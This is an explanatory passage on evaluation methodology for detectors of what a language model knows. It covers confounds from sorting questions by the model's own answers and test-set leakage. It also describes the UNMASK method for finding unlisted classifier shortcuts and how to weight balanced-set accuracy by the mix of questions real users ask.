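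Sorting questions by what a model knows relies on the model's own answers, which can bias the result. Some of its correct answers will be lucky guesses, so its accuracy on those questions would fall on a second attempt even if nothing else changed. A researcher who had added famous wrong options between attempts might attribute the fall to them. To avoid this, researchers can sort the questions using one set of answers and run the test on another, with an unchanged control condition for comparison. If the detector uses the model's confidence, confidence should not also determine which facts count as known, because the detector would then succeed by construction.

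The sorting also produces a different test set for each model. The same question can fall into the obscure-and-known cell for one model and the obscure-and-unknown cell for another, as Lehmann and colleagues note about their cells. Two detectors for the same model can share a test set, but a fair comparison of two models should use only the questions that fall into the same cell for both.

Finally, the test set must not influence any choice about the detector, such as its threshold or the layer it reads. On one dataset, Sheng and colleagues found that choosing a setting on the test data instead of on separate validation data improved their three methods' results by 0.03 to 0.04 on the adjusted integral. The best method stayed the best, but gains of that size could change the ranking when scores are closer. Part of the balanced set can be used for tuning if the rest is kept for testing, although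 this again raises the number of rare questions required.

### Finding shortcuts nobody listed

All these checks depend on someone thinking of the confound. In August 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, introduced a method for finding shortcuts that nobody has listed. Their main task was to judge whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. The method has four stages:

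1. **Proposal.** A language model reads batches of training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short program that returns true or false, such as whether the second sentence contains "never" or "not".
2. **Statistical testing.** After removing duplicates and repairing faulty programs, the method checks which patterns are linked to a label. It tests them on one part of the data and keeps only those that pass again on another part.
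3. **Screening.** The method checks whether the classifier wrongly predicts the linked label more often when the pattern is present.
4. **Editing.** One language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the right label, and another checks the rewrite. If the classifier's probability for the linked label falls by enough, the method counts the pattern as a shortcut that the classifier uses.

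The method is useful because it separates the second stage from the last, and a pattern can predict the label in the data without influencing the classifier. From 625 proposals, ten patterns passed the statistical tests. The edits confirmed nine of them for BERT and six for RoBERTa, including the familiar shortcuts based on shared words and negation. On film reviews, the statistical tests also found strong patterns, but the edits confirmed none of the 13 that had enough examples to test. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because words such as "stupid" and "excellent" are part of the sentiment the classifier is supposed to detect.

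The pattern with the strongest statistical link failed the editing test for both classifiers. It combined words such as "always" in the first sentence with words such as "never" in the second. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong correlation in the data need not affect a model. But the test may have had too few examples, since the pattern appeared in only 1% of the contradictions. The probability still fell by 7.4 points on average, more than for two of the patterns they confirmed for BERT.

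Applied to the thousand questions, the method could propose rules such as "the question asks for a date" or "the name has more than three words". It would be worse at finding fame, because the text of a question doesn't include how famous a name is. Researchers could address this by giving the programs each entity's page views as an extra input. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the method misses any shortcut a simple program can't express, including those based on topic or style.

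The editing stage would also need to change, because the text of a question doesn't show whether a model knows the answer. In their task, a second language model can read an edited pair and confirm that the label is the same, and an audit found that 94 of 100 accepted edits preserved it. Here, researchers would have to measure the model's knowledge again each time an edit changes the name or the fact requested. Even then, an edit usually changes more than one property of a question, so the pattern may not account for all of the measured effect.

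### What a balanced score does not estimate

Accuracy on a balanced set is not an estimate of accuracy in ordinary use, because real questions don't come in four equal groups. To estimate that, researchers need the share of each cell among the questions people actually ask:

expected accuracy = Σ (share of cell in use) × (accuracy in cell).

Suppose users ask a thousand questions, of which 700 are famous-and-known, 200 famous-and-unknown, 20 obscure-and-known and 80 obscure-and-unknown. The fame-only detector would be right on 78% of them, the knowledge-based one on 85% and the mixed one on 87%. The mixed detector is the most accurate for these users, although the knowledge-based one does better on the balanced set. But the mixed detector would be wrong on 88 of the 220 conflicting questions (40%), compared with 39 of the 780 aligned ones (5%).

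The estimate also assumes that the test questions in each cell resemble the ones users ask. Targeted collection can produce questions that users rarely ask, such as who taught Maradona at primary school. A separate random sample of real questions avoids this problem and also provides the cell shares for the formula.
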